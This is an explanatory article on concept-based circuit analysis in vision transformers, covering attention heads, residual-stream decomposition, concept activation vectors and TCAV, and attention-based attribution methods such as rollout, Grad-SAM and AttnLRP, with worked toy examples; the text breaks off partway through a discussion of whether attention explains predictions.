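# Concept-Based Circuit Analysis of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers

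## Attention heads, concepts and circuits in a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies images. It cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of layers. In every layer, units called attention heads copy information from one token to another. The network then produces a raw score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit.

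Concept-based circuit analysis is an attempt to identify which attention heads deal with concepts a person would recognise, such as stripes, dogs or written text, and how those heads combine to produce the model's prediction. Researchers usually choose a vector that represents the concept and compare it with what each head attends to or adds to the output. Interpreting this comparison requires knowing how the model works, so it helps to follow one image through one model.

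### One image through ViT-B/32

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built the ViT by changing the existing text transformer as little as they could. ViT-B/32 is their "Base" model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. They trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, which divide into a seven-by-seven grid of 49 patches. Each patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and a learned linear map turns these into a token of 768 numbers. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid, because nothing else would record where a patch came from.

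A fiftieth token, the CLS token, goes in front of the others. It starts as the same learned vector for every image, so at first it contains no information about the image being processed.

The tokens then pass through twelve layers. Each layer has twelve attention heads that work in parallel, for 144 heads in total across the model, followed by an MLP, a small two-layer network that processes every token separately. Before each of these two steps, layer normalisation rescales the numbers in each token to a standard mean and spread. After the last layer, a linear map turns the CLS token into the class logits, and the other 49 tokens are not used.

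Since the MLPs never mix tokens, all the information about the image in the final CLS token must have reached it through attention heads. This is a good reason to study heads, though they may not do all the computation, because the MLPs can transform the information that heads deliver.

### What one head does

Write $x_j$ for token $j$ after normalisation. Leaving out bias terms, a head has four learned matrices and computes:

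$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}$$

$$o_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Every token gets a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, each of 64 numbers (768 divided among twelve heads). The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token, and the second line, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The CLS token has fifty weights, one for each patch and one for itself. The head then averages the values with those weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns the average back into a vector of 768 numbers.

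The last line hides something useful. $W_O$ and $W_V$ are both fixed matrices, so one can multiply them together and write

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, highlighted this form because it separates the weights $A_{ij}$, which determine where the head reads, from the product $W_O W_V$, which determines what it writes given what it has read. "Reading" and "writing" are names for multiplying by a matrix and adding the result to a token. In an example from *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026), the attention weights route information from a patch showing an apple to the CLS token, while the value-output matrix determines that this information is "redness".

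The attention weights are recomputed for every image, while $W_O W_V$ stays the same. Because each value vector has only 64 numbers, a head's outputs for all images lie in a single subspace of at most 64 dimensions within the 768-dimensional space.

Suppose two heads both give a weight of 0.3 to the same patch of a zebra's flank. One writes a vector that raises the zebra logit, and the other writes a vector orthogonal to the first, which leaves the logit unchanged. Their attention maps would look identical at that patch. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) build explanations from attention weights in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, but they acknowledge that these weights do not directly determine the output.

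The separation between where a head looks and what it picks up is less clean in a deep model than in theory. Elhage and colleagues justify it with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record all the attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear function of its inputs. But in an ordinary run the weights aren't frozen, and where a head looks and what it picks up both depend on what earlier layers have written. An early head can change what a later head picks up, through the values, or where it looks, through the queries and keys.

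### The residual stream is a sum

A layer does not replace a token. It adds to it. Researchers call the running total for each token its residual stream, and for the CLS token of ViT-B/32 the total after twelve layers is

$$x_{\text{CLS}}^{(12)} = x_{\text{CLS}}^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{12} m_l$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at the CLS token, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. So the final vector is a sum of 157 terms: the starting vector, 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Each head's term is itself a sum over the fifty tokens it read from, so one can go further and ask what one head took from one patch.

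The logit for class $c$ is the dot product of a learned vector $w_c$ and the final CLS token. Because that token is a sum that includes each head's output, the logit is also a sum, in which each head has its own term. A head's term in the zebra logit is its direct contribution, which may be positive, negative or close to zero.

Layer normalisation slightly complicates splitting the logits into contributions from each head, because the model applies it once more before computing them. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) record the mean and standard deviation of the final token for each image and treat both as constants, so normalisation becomes a multiplication and a shift. They fold the multiplication into the final matrix and divide the shift equally among the attention terms. Dividing it equally leaves the ranking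 of heads unchanged, though it can move a head's contribution from just above zero to just below.

The result describes this run exactly, but it doesn't predict what the model would do without a given head. The spread depends on all 157 terms, so removing one rescales the others. More seriously, removing a head would change the inputs to later layers. A head in layer 3 might add nothing directly to the zebra logit and still matter a great deal, because a head in layer 11 uses its output to locate the zebra.

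Gandelsman and colleagues studied CLIP, a model whose image encoder learned to match pictures with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with vectors for phrases like "an image of a zebra". In the final sum for a large ViT, they replaced the direct contribution of every MLP with its average over many images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same to all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but including the last four greatly reduced accuracy. The experiment changed only the final sum and left intact everything the late heads had received from earlier layers. It therefore shows which layers contribute directly to the output, and the MLPs and early heads may still have done much of the earlier computation that the late heads rely on.

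### What it means for a head to carry a concept

In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can name and sort images by, such as "striped", "dog" or "taken in winter". Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, call the notion "elusive to define" and use a practical definition, in which a concept is whatever a set of positive examples has in common and is represented by a single vector. In their vision experiments, each concept is one of the model's own classes, such as "zebra", and its vector is $w_c$. A concept that isn't a class, such as "striped", has no such vector, so researchers have to make one from example images, for instance by training a linear classifier to tell striped pictures from others.

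Saying that a head "carries" a concept could mean that the head attends to the patches where the concept is visible, that it writes along the concept's vector, or that disabling the head changes the prediction. A head could meet any one of these criteria without meeting the other two. For example, it might attend to the zebra patches but write information about the savannah.

Some heads appear to specialise. Gandelsman and colleagues searched for the phrases that best account for the output of each late head in a CLIP model. They found one head whose phrases describe shapes (a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval), another for colours and another for counting. Many other heads have phrases with no obvious common theme. The top five for one head include dogs, a bridge, the letter R and ancient castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent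 property, that the list of candidate phrases may lack the right one, or that the head may make sense only together with other heads.

There are also fewer heads than concepts. ViT-B/32 has 144 heads, while ImageNet alone has a thousand classes, not counting textures, colours and places. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) makes the same point about a CLIP model of a different design, and argues that each head therefore encodes several concepts. One response is to label units smaller than a head, as Gentile and colleagues do by splitting each head's value-output matrix into separate directions.

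The first question is which heads carry a given concept, in some stated sense of "carry". The second is how to tell whether the answer is true of the model or just a product of the method. Su and colleagues score every head by how closely its output aligns with the concept vector and keep the highest-scoring few. Some heads will rank highest for any vector, even a random one, so a ranking alone can't show that those heads carry the concept. Su and colleagues also rescale the chosen heads to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

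### Circuits, and where the idea came from

If several heads are involved, a circuit describes how they fit together. The term comes from work on convolutional networks, an older kind of vision model that slides small grids of fixed weights across the image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied one such network, InceptionV1, and defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. One circuit in InceptionV1 combines simpler detectors for lines and early curves into curve detectors. Later layers combine detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a detector for a dog's head.

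Their evidence for the curve detectors was unusually thorough. They generated images that excite the units, looked at which photographs excite them, rotated those photographs, and traced the units' incoming and outgoing connections. They then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their understanding of how it worked, and got units that behaved much like the originals. They also reported a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could not find anything that all three have in common.

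Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to language models the following year, but had to change the approach. In a convolutional network, the weight between two neurons is the same for every image, so one can hope to work out the algorithm from the weights, but a transformer's attention weights between tokens depend on the input. The researchers studied very small models of one or two layers and left out MLPs because they had had much less success in understanding them. A ViT has an MLP in every layer, so their equations describe only part of it.

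Later researchers automated the search for circuits in language models, and the meaning of "circuit" changed. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) brings the automated approach to ViTs and treats the whole model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLPs, the connections are what one component passes to another through the residual stream, and a circuit is any subset of the connections. ViT-B/32 has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, before counting any MLPs, which is too many to inspect by eye. Unlike the nodes in *Zoom In*, which were features that somebody claimed to understand, these nodes are just components, so one can find a circuit without knowing what its parts compute.

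Such a circuit must be faithful, meaning that the model still does the task when only the circuit works normally. The companion notion, completeness, concerns whether removing the circuit also removes the behaviour. Żukowska and colleagues write that faithfulness ensures that a circuit accounts for the behaviour and doesn't merely correlate with it. That seems too strong, because two quite different sets of connections could each be enough to keep the accuracy up, and both would then count as faithful.

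### Why images are harder than text

Testing a circuit's faithfulness means switching off the rest of the model and replacing its activations. The replacements usually come from running the model on a second input that lacks whatever is being studied.

This is often easy with text. To study how a model completes "The capital of France is", researchers can change "France" to "Italy" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

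An image has no such word, and a zebra may cover twenty of the 49 patches, several of them half zebra and half grass. Painting those patches grey gives a picture unlike anything in the training data, so the grey area may affect the model's output as well as the missing zebra. Żukowska and colleagues therefore use pictures in which one program has outlined the object and another has filled the hole with plausible background. This works for objects, but stripes have no outline of their own, and cutting out the striped region removes the whole animal. The researchers expect newer inpainting methods to handle such concepts, but the circuits they extract are for whole classes and for text added to a picture to mislead the model.

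A concept also does not stay where it appeared in the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head attends, and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of it. After a layer or two, the token at the zebra's position can therefore hold information from elsewhere, and tokens in the grass can hold information about the zebra. Other concepts, such as the number of animals or the season, never had a specific position.

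The fill can also leave traces. If the inpainted grass is slightly too smooth, heads that respond to smoothness will behave differently in the two runs, and a search for the zebra circuit may well return them.

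## How a concept becomes a vector

A class such as "zebra" already has a vector in the model's final matrix. For a concept like "striped", researchers have to make one, either from example pictures or, in a CLIP model, from the word.

A toy layer can show how these methods work and where their results differ. Suppose each of its activations has two numbers instead of 768. Two striped pictures produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two plain pictures produce (1, 1) and (3, 3).

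### Two vectors from the same four pictures

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV). To make a CAV for a concept such as stripes, researchers run two sets of pictures through the model, one showing the concept and the other usually chosen at random, and record the activations $a$ at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart, which gives a weight vector $v$ and an offset $b$ such that $v \cdot a + b$ is positive for striped pictures and negative for the rest. The CAV is $v$ scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

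The toy layer's first number exceeds its second by 2 for both striped pictures and equals it for both plain ones. A support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest margin, therefore gives the CAV (0.71, −0.71), and its boundary classifies all four pictures correctly.

The alternative is to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a(x)$$

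Here $P$ and $N$ are the two sets of pictures. The averages are (4, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference in means is (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1.

The two vectors are 45 degrees apart. The second number has the same average in both sets, yet the classifier gives it as much weight as the first, because the pictures also vary in some way unrelated to stripes, such as brightness, which raises both numbers together. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels that variation and so helps classify the pictures, but this doesn't mean that adding stripes to a picture would lower the second number.

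Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured how much this matters in convolutional networks. They added timestamps to skin photographs, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped the parts of synthetic birds, so that each image with the concept had a matching version without it. The change in activations between the two versions gave a reference direction. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, one of the networks they tested, the difference in means was closer to this direction than the classifier's CAV was, although the classifier better separated images with the concept from those without it.

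The comparison somewhat favours the difference in means, because averaging the changes over many pairs of twins is also a difference in means. Pahde and colleagues partly avoid this problem in a second experiment, where they retrained the skin model with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector to stop it from relying on the timestamp. Before retraining, a heatmap method assigned 62% of the relevance to the timestamp. This fell to 26% when the vector came from the difference in means, but stayed at 54% or higher when it came from any of four classifiers. In another network, ResNet18, the difference in means only reduced it from 30% to 28%.

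*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) nevertheless reports that different ways of computing CAVs give very similar vectors. The training settings may explain some of the disagreement. A strong penalty on large weights pushes a linear classifier towards the difference in means. Pahde and colleagues also found that rescaling the activations first brought the classifiers' CAVs closer to the true direction, though not as close as the difference in means.

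A weakness of the difference in means is that it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the striped pictures mostly show animals on grass and the others mostly show rooms, the vector also represents grass. When there is no suitable negative set, Su and colleagues subtract nothing. In the toy layer, this would give (4, 2), which includes a component common to all four pictures.

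### Class rows and text embeddings

The vector for a class is its row $w_c$ in the final matrix, so obtaining it requires no example pictures and no training. If the row for "zebra" is (2, 1) and the row for "horse" is (0, 1), a final token of (3, 1) gives logits of 7 for zebra and 1 for horse.

Unlike a CAV, this vector is certain to affect the zebra logit. But it represents whatever the model uses to recognise zebras, perhaps including grass, so it can't isolate stripes. It also contains more than the model needs to choose between classes. In the example, the second number adds the same amount to both logits, so it doesn't affect whether the model predicts a zebra or a horse. In general, adding one fixed vector to every class row leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but it changes the angle between each row and every head's output. A ranking of heads by that angle could therefore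 change even when the model's predictions don't. Subtracting the horse row from the zebra row removes the shared part.

CLIP's text encoder turns any phrase, such as "striped", into a vector $t$ in a space that it shares with the image encoder. A picture's score for the phrase is the cosine similarity between $t$ and the picture's vector, so $t$ acts like a class's row in a classifier's weight matrix. If the picture's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the vectors for "striped" and "spotted" are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), the cosines are 0.96 and 0.60. The image encoder ends with a linear map $P$ from the final CLS token $x$ to the shared space. Since $t \cdot (Px) = (P^\top t) \cdot x$, the vector $P^\top t$ represents the phrase in the residual stream, where researchers can compare it with the heads' outputs.

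A text embedding represents the word as captions use it, which may not be what the researcher has in mind. If captions that mention stripes mostly describe shirts, a high cosine might reflect clothing more than texture. Class rows and text embeddings are also both defined at the end of the network, and a head in an early layer may write information about stripes in a form that later layers have yet to convert. When they studied CLIP, Wenkmann and Garreau used similarity to the text embedding of "a photo of a zebra" as the model's output, but made their concept vectors from pictures, at the fourth and eighth layers of the image encoder.

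### The directional derivative and the TCAV score

Having made a vector, one can test whether moving an activation along it changes the prediction. Write $g_c(a)$ for the logit of class $c$ as a function of the activation $a$ at the chosen layer, so that $g_c$ contains all the layers after it. The sensitivity of one picture to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\frac{g_c(a + \varepsilon v) - g_c(a)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla g_c(a) \cdot v$$

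Suppose the zebra logit in the toy network is the product of the two numbers, $g_c(a) = a_1 a_2$. The gradient is then $(a_2, a_1)$, which is (1, 4) for a zebra picture with activation (4, 1). The derivative is 1 along the difference in means, (1, 0). It is 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 4, or about −2.1, along the classifier's CAV, (0.71, −0.71).

Testing with CAVs (TCAV) turns these derivatives into one number for a class, namely the fraction of the class's pictures for which the derivative is positive:

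$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

For example, four zebra pictures might have activations (4, 1), (5, 3), (3, 4) and (6, 3). Along the difference in means, their derivatives are 1, 3, 4 and 3, so the TCAV score is 1. Along the CAV, they are −2.1, −1.4, 0.7 and −2.1, so the score is 0.25. Stripes therefore seem to favour "zebra" in all four pictures or to count against it in three, depending only on how the vector was made.

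The score also discards the size of the derivative, so a barely positive value counts as much as a large one. It is also only informative if some nonlinear computation follows the chosen layer. Once the model has normalised the final CLS token, the zebra logit is $w_c \cdot x$, and its gradient is $w_c for every picture. The derivative along a given vector then has the same sign for every picture, so almost any vector, including a random one, scores either 0 or 1.

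### Decodable concepts and used concepts

A classifier's accuracy shows whether the activations contain a concept. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from whether the model uses the concept for its prediction, which the directional derivative is meant to test. For example, a ViT's patch tokens after the last layer may contain enough information for a classifier to detect stripes perfectly. But the model computes its logits from the CLS token alone, so the derivative of every logit with respect to those patch tokens is zero.

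A poor vector can also give a nonzero derivative for a concept that the model ignores. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which the class score is $a_1 - a_2$ and the concept moves activations along (1, 1), so adding the concept doesn't change the score. The derivative along the difference in means was correctly zero, but the derivative along the classifier's CAV was positive or negative depending on the direction of unrelated variation in the data.

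They also tried the reverse case, with synthetic birds whose class depended on exactly one part. TCAV scores from the difference in means were as far as possible from the neutral value of 0.5 in all three networks, while scores from the classifiers fell short in two. But this test measures only the distance from 0.5, so a score of 0 would have counted as a success even for a part that helps the prediction.

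Correlated concepts create a harder problem, because the vector for one may also encode the other. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024) trained networks on synthetic pictures of coloured, textured shapes and tested the class "striped triangles". When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only the vectors for stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, the vector for red also had high scores.

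Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the second network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in a test set of 5,000 pictures. That isn't conclusive, since a network could treat red as additional evidence for a triangle and still make no mistakes. The TCAV score alone can't settle the matter, because it would be equally high whether or not the network used colour. In a third version, red and triangles always appeared together, and their CAVs were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept. With no examples of one without the other, neither a classifier nor a difference in means can separate them.

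### What the concept is compared with

The negative pictures affect the vector as much as the positive ones, although they receive less attention. Nicolson and colleagues saw this in a network that detects melanoma. For medical concepts such as irregular blood vessels, classifiers trained with random skin pictures as negatives reached only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Using negatives that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%.

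But the new vector for regular blood vessels was now most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, apparently because both concepts shared the same negative set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though many of the scores agreed across layers.

One remedy is the relative CAV, which Eggen and colleagues describe as separating one named concept from another instead of from random pictures. Contrasting striped animals with spotted ones would keep much of what the two sets share, such as fur and grass, out of the vector. But the vector then represents stripes as opposed to spots, so a positive derivative could mean that stripes favour the class or that spots count against it. A relative CAV also doesn't help when the two sets differ in some other way, for instance if all the spotted animals are cats.

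### Layers and tokens

A concept has a different vector at every layer, and results from different layers can conflict. In the synthetic pictures, Nicolson and colleagues found that crosses seemed to favour "solid red squares" at one layer and to count against it at the next, although the classifiers at every layer were more than 93% accurate. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to favour "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but had no such effect at earlier layers.

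To see how common this is, they computed the fraction $p$ of layers whose TCAV score lies above the average for random CAVs, and defined consistency as $|2(p - 0.5)|$. Consistency is 1 when all layers agree on the direction and 0 when they split evenly. It averaged 0.841 for the synthetic pictures and 0.868 for six classes and sixteen concepts in ResNet-50. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively, but consistency was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14%, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

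Some disagreement between layers is inevitable. Nicolson and colleagues prove that a vector at one layer can have exactly the same effect on every input as a vector at a later layer only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a periodic one whose period is the first vector. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. In a ViT, the residual stream carries an added vector forward unchanged, but later heads and MLPs also respond to it, in ways that vary between images. Nicolson and colleagues recommend making CAVs at several layers, which at least reveals any conflict.

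In a ViT, one must also choose which tokens to use. ViT-B/32 has fifty, and one can use the CLS token, average the patch tokens, or join all fifty into a vector of 38,400 numbers. A classifier can't detect stripes from the CLS token before the first layer, because the token is still the same for every image. Su and colleagues note that choosing the layer and position may require trying many combinations. Some of these may give the expected answer by chance. Eggen and colleagues instead compute a derivative for each token and weight it by attention.

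If the vector covers several positions, it can also represent where the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues made separate vectors for stripes on the left and right of the image, and these gave different results for a class that depended on the side. Most of their evidence comes from convolutional networks, but they report preliminary signs of this effect in transformers. Randomly flipping the example images can remove some of this dependence on position, and in the melanoma network it improved the accuracy of the CAVs for dark borders, dark corners and rulers.

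### Random examples and repeated runs

Even with the layer, token and concept pictures fixed, a different random sample of negative pictures gives a different CAV. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This handles chance results, such as a random vector that happens to score 1, but not correlated concepts. If every red shape in the data is a triangle, the vector for red will partly represent triangles each time.

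Wenkmann and Garreau studied how many random pictures are enough. They used between 10 and 300 at a time and computed fifty CAVs for each number. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. Their main results on images are for ResNet-50, but ViT-B/16, a ViT with smaller patches, behaved similarly.

In many settings, the variance of TCAV scores fell at first and then levelled off, even as the CAVs continued to stabilise. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to pictures whose derivative is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of such a derivative, and each flip moves the score by a full picture. They therefore recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores. For uses that depend on the vector itself, they recommend putting as many random pictures as possible into one difference in means. Comparing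 a vector with the outputs of heads is one such use.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to split the sample. They model the derivative for one picture as normally distributed around its true value $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2/N$ for $N$ examples. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, a single CAV trained on 400 examples gives the correct sign with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{400} \times 0.1) = \Phi(2) \approx 0.98$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Splitting the examples among four CAVs lowers this probability to $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$ for each, which pulls their average towards the neutral value of 0.5. Splitting does help, however, when the concept has no effect. Each CAV's sign is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so a single vote has variance 0.25, and averaging four votes reduces this to about 0.06.

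Their alternative trains one CAV on all the examples and counts each picture as $\Phi(S/\tau)$ instead of 0 or 1, where $S$ is the picture's derivative and $\tau$ is the estimated standard deviation of that derivative over different samples. A derivative of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 would count as 0.69. They tested this on a ResNet-18 that classifies birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redraws of the examples. Ordinary TCAV scores consistently varied most, and a version of the smooth score designed to match the average over several runs varied least. The concept rankings hardly changed.

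Some attributes are more common in some species, so a vector made from all the birds at once may partly represent species. To check for this in the same experiment, Schnoor and colleagues made a second vector by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the results. The fraction of pictures with a positive derivative sometimes differed considerably between the two vectors. When they judged the smooth scores against the second vector, using more examples sometimes slightly increased the error, because the scores were converging to the value for the first vector.

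## What attention weights say about a prediction

A concept vector represents what a head might be processing. Researchers also need to measure how much each patch or head mattered to a prediction. Many base this measure on attention weights because they are easy to record and already look like importance scores.

### Attention and its gradient

Suppose an image has three patches, showing a zebra's flank, grass and the sky. Suppose also that a single head in the last layer produces the entire zebra logit. The CLS token gives the three patches attention weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and none to itself. Raw attention uses these weights as the patches' scores, so the grass ranks first and the flank last. In a real ViT, one would usually average the CLS token's weights over the heads of the last layer.

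Attention weights don't include what the head copies from each patch. Multiplying a patch's token by $W_O W_V$ and taking the dot product with the zebra row $w_c$ gives the amount the patch would add to the zebra logit if it received all the attention. If these amounts are 4, 1 and −2 for three patches with attention weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the logit is 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.7.

They are also the gradients of the logit with respect to the three weights, since raising the flank's weight by 0.01 adds 0.04. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reverses the order of the flank and the grass:

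| Patch | Attention weight | Gradient | Product | Product with negative gradients set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sky | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | 0 |

The last column follows Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, who developed their method for BERT, a text transformer. For head $h$ in layer $l$, with attention matrix $A^{l,h}$ and class logit $s$, they compute

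$$H^{l,h} = A^{l,h} \circ \mathrm{ReLU}(G^{l,h}), \qquad G^{l,h} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{l,h}}$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, the score of token $j$ is the average over $L$ layers, $M$ heads and $N$ attending tokens:

$$r_j = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H^{l,h}_{ij}$$

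Barkan and colleagues discard negative gradients because many of BERT's attention weights are close to zero and have negative gradients, and together these can cancel the few large positive terms. On film reviews, they kept the 30% of words that each method ranked highest and masked the rest. BERT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.957 on the full text and 0.837 with the words chosen by attention alone. With the words chosen by the product of attention and gradient, it was 0.743 without clipping and 0.949 with clipping, which is Grad-SAM. The clipped gradient alone reached 0.946, so most of the improvement over raw attention came from the gradient.

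Treating each weight as if it could change alone is also a problem, because the weights must add up to 1 and a patch can only gain attention that other patches lose. Suppose all three patches also shared a component that raised the logit by 3. The gradients would be 7, 4 and 1, and the products would be 1.4, 2.0 and 0.3. The grass would rank first again, even though the head would add those 3 points however it distributed its attention. Eggen and colleagues derive the product as a first-order Taylor approximation around a baseline in which every attention weight is zero, which softmax can never produce.

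### Rollout

By the last layer, the grass token may contain information from the flank, so attention to the grass could really be attention to the zebra. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the original patches. They average the attention matrices of a layer's heads to get $\bar{A}^{(l)}$, mix in the identity matrix $I$ to account for the residual stream, and multiply the results across layers:

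$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The CLS token's row of $R$ gives the patch scores. For example, suppose that in the layer before the toy head, the grass token's attention weights were 0.8 on the flank and 0.2 on itself, while every other token attended only to itself. With the identity mixed in, the grass token's weights become 0.4 on the flank and 0.6 on itself. In the last layer, the CLS token's mixed weights are 0.5 on itself, 0.1 on the flank, 0.25 on the grass and 0.15 on the sky. The flank's rollout score is 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the other two patches score 0.15 each.

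The flank now comes first, but rollout still ignores the MLPs and what the heads copy. It also gives the same map for every class and assumes that attention and the existing token always matter equally. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats "influence" in rollout as a property of the multiplied matrices, which may not match how the model's tokens change.

In a six-layer text model, Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect on the prediction. The rank correlation between these effects and the final layer's scores averaged 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a larger sentiment classifier, they used gradients as the reference and found correlations of only 0.09 and 0.13. They advise caution because the method makes "many simplifying assumptions".

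### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and works backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each operation until it reaches the pixels. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$, weights $W_{ji}$ and outputs $z_j$, the usual rule gives input $i$ a share in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

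The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The relevances in each layer add up to the logit, apart from what $\varepsilon$ and the bias terms absorb.

Attention needs further rules, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half of each product's relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. In the toy head, the products are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6, so the three weights receive 0.4, 0.25 and −0.3, and the values receive the same. The values' share continues back to the patch tokens. The weights' share goes back through the softmax to the attention scores $z_j$:

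$$R_{z_j} = z_j\Big(R_{A_j} - A_j\sum_m R_{A_m}\Big)$$

The term in brackets is 0.33 for the flank, 0.075 for the grass and −0.405 for the sky. These add up to zero, so the rule accounts for patches competing for attention. The grass value is small because extra attention to the grass would come partly from the flank. The relevance of the scores is then split equally between queries and keys.

This softmax step doesn't conserve relevance among the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to a hidden bias term, because softmax returns equal weights even when every score is zero. They also found that noise is much more visible in ViTs than in language models, so for ViTs they replace the $\varepsilon$-rule in linear layers with a variant that reduces it.

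An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. In the toy head, the patches would receive 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6, which are the unclipped products. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) compares the scores from both variants with the effect of removing one word at a time from BERT's input. CP-LRP agreed better with these effects, and treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and late layers. However, AttnLRP had done better on tests that add or remove many words in order of importance.

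You et al. also show that the relevances produced by the equal split depend on the order of operations. If a model computes 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4, the relevances of the three numbers are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they are 12, 6 and 6. The output is 24 both times, and setting any of the numbers to zero makes the output zero. AttnLRP's scores therefore depend on how the model is written as well as on what it computes.

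### Does attention explain anything?

The best-known argument against using attention weights as explanations comes from work on text models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste", but they found weights that emphasised "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across the reviews, attention correlated only weakly (about 0.3) with the effect of removing individual words.

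Alternative weights can be easy to find because many combinations can produce the same logit. In the toy head, three weights produce one zebra logit. Weights of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 also give 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, although the head no longer attends to the zebra.

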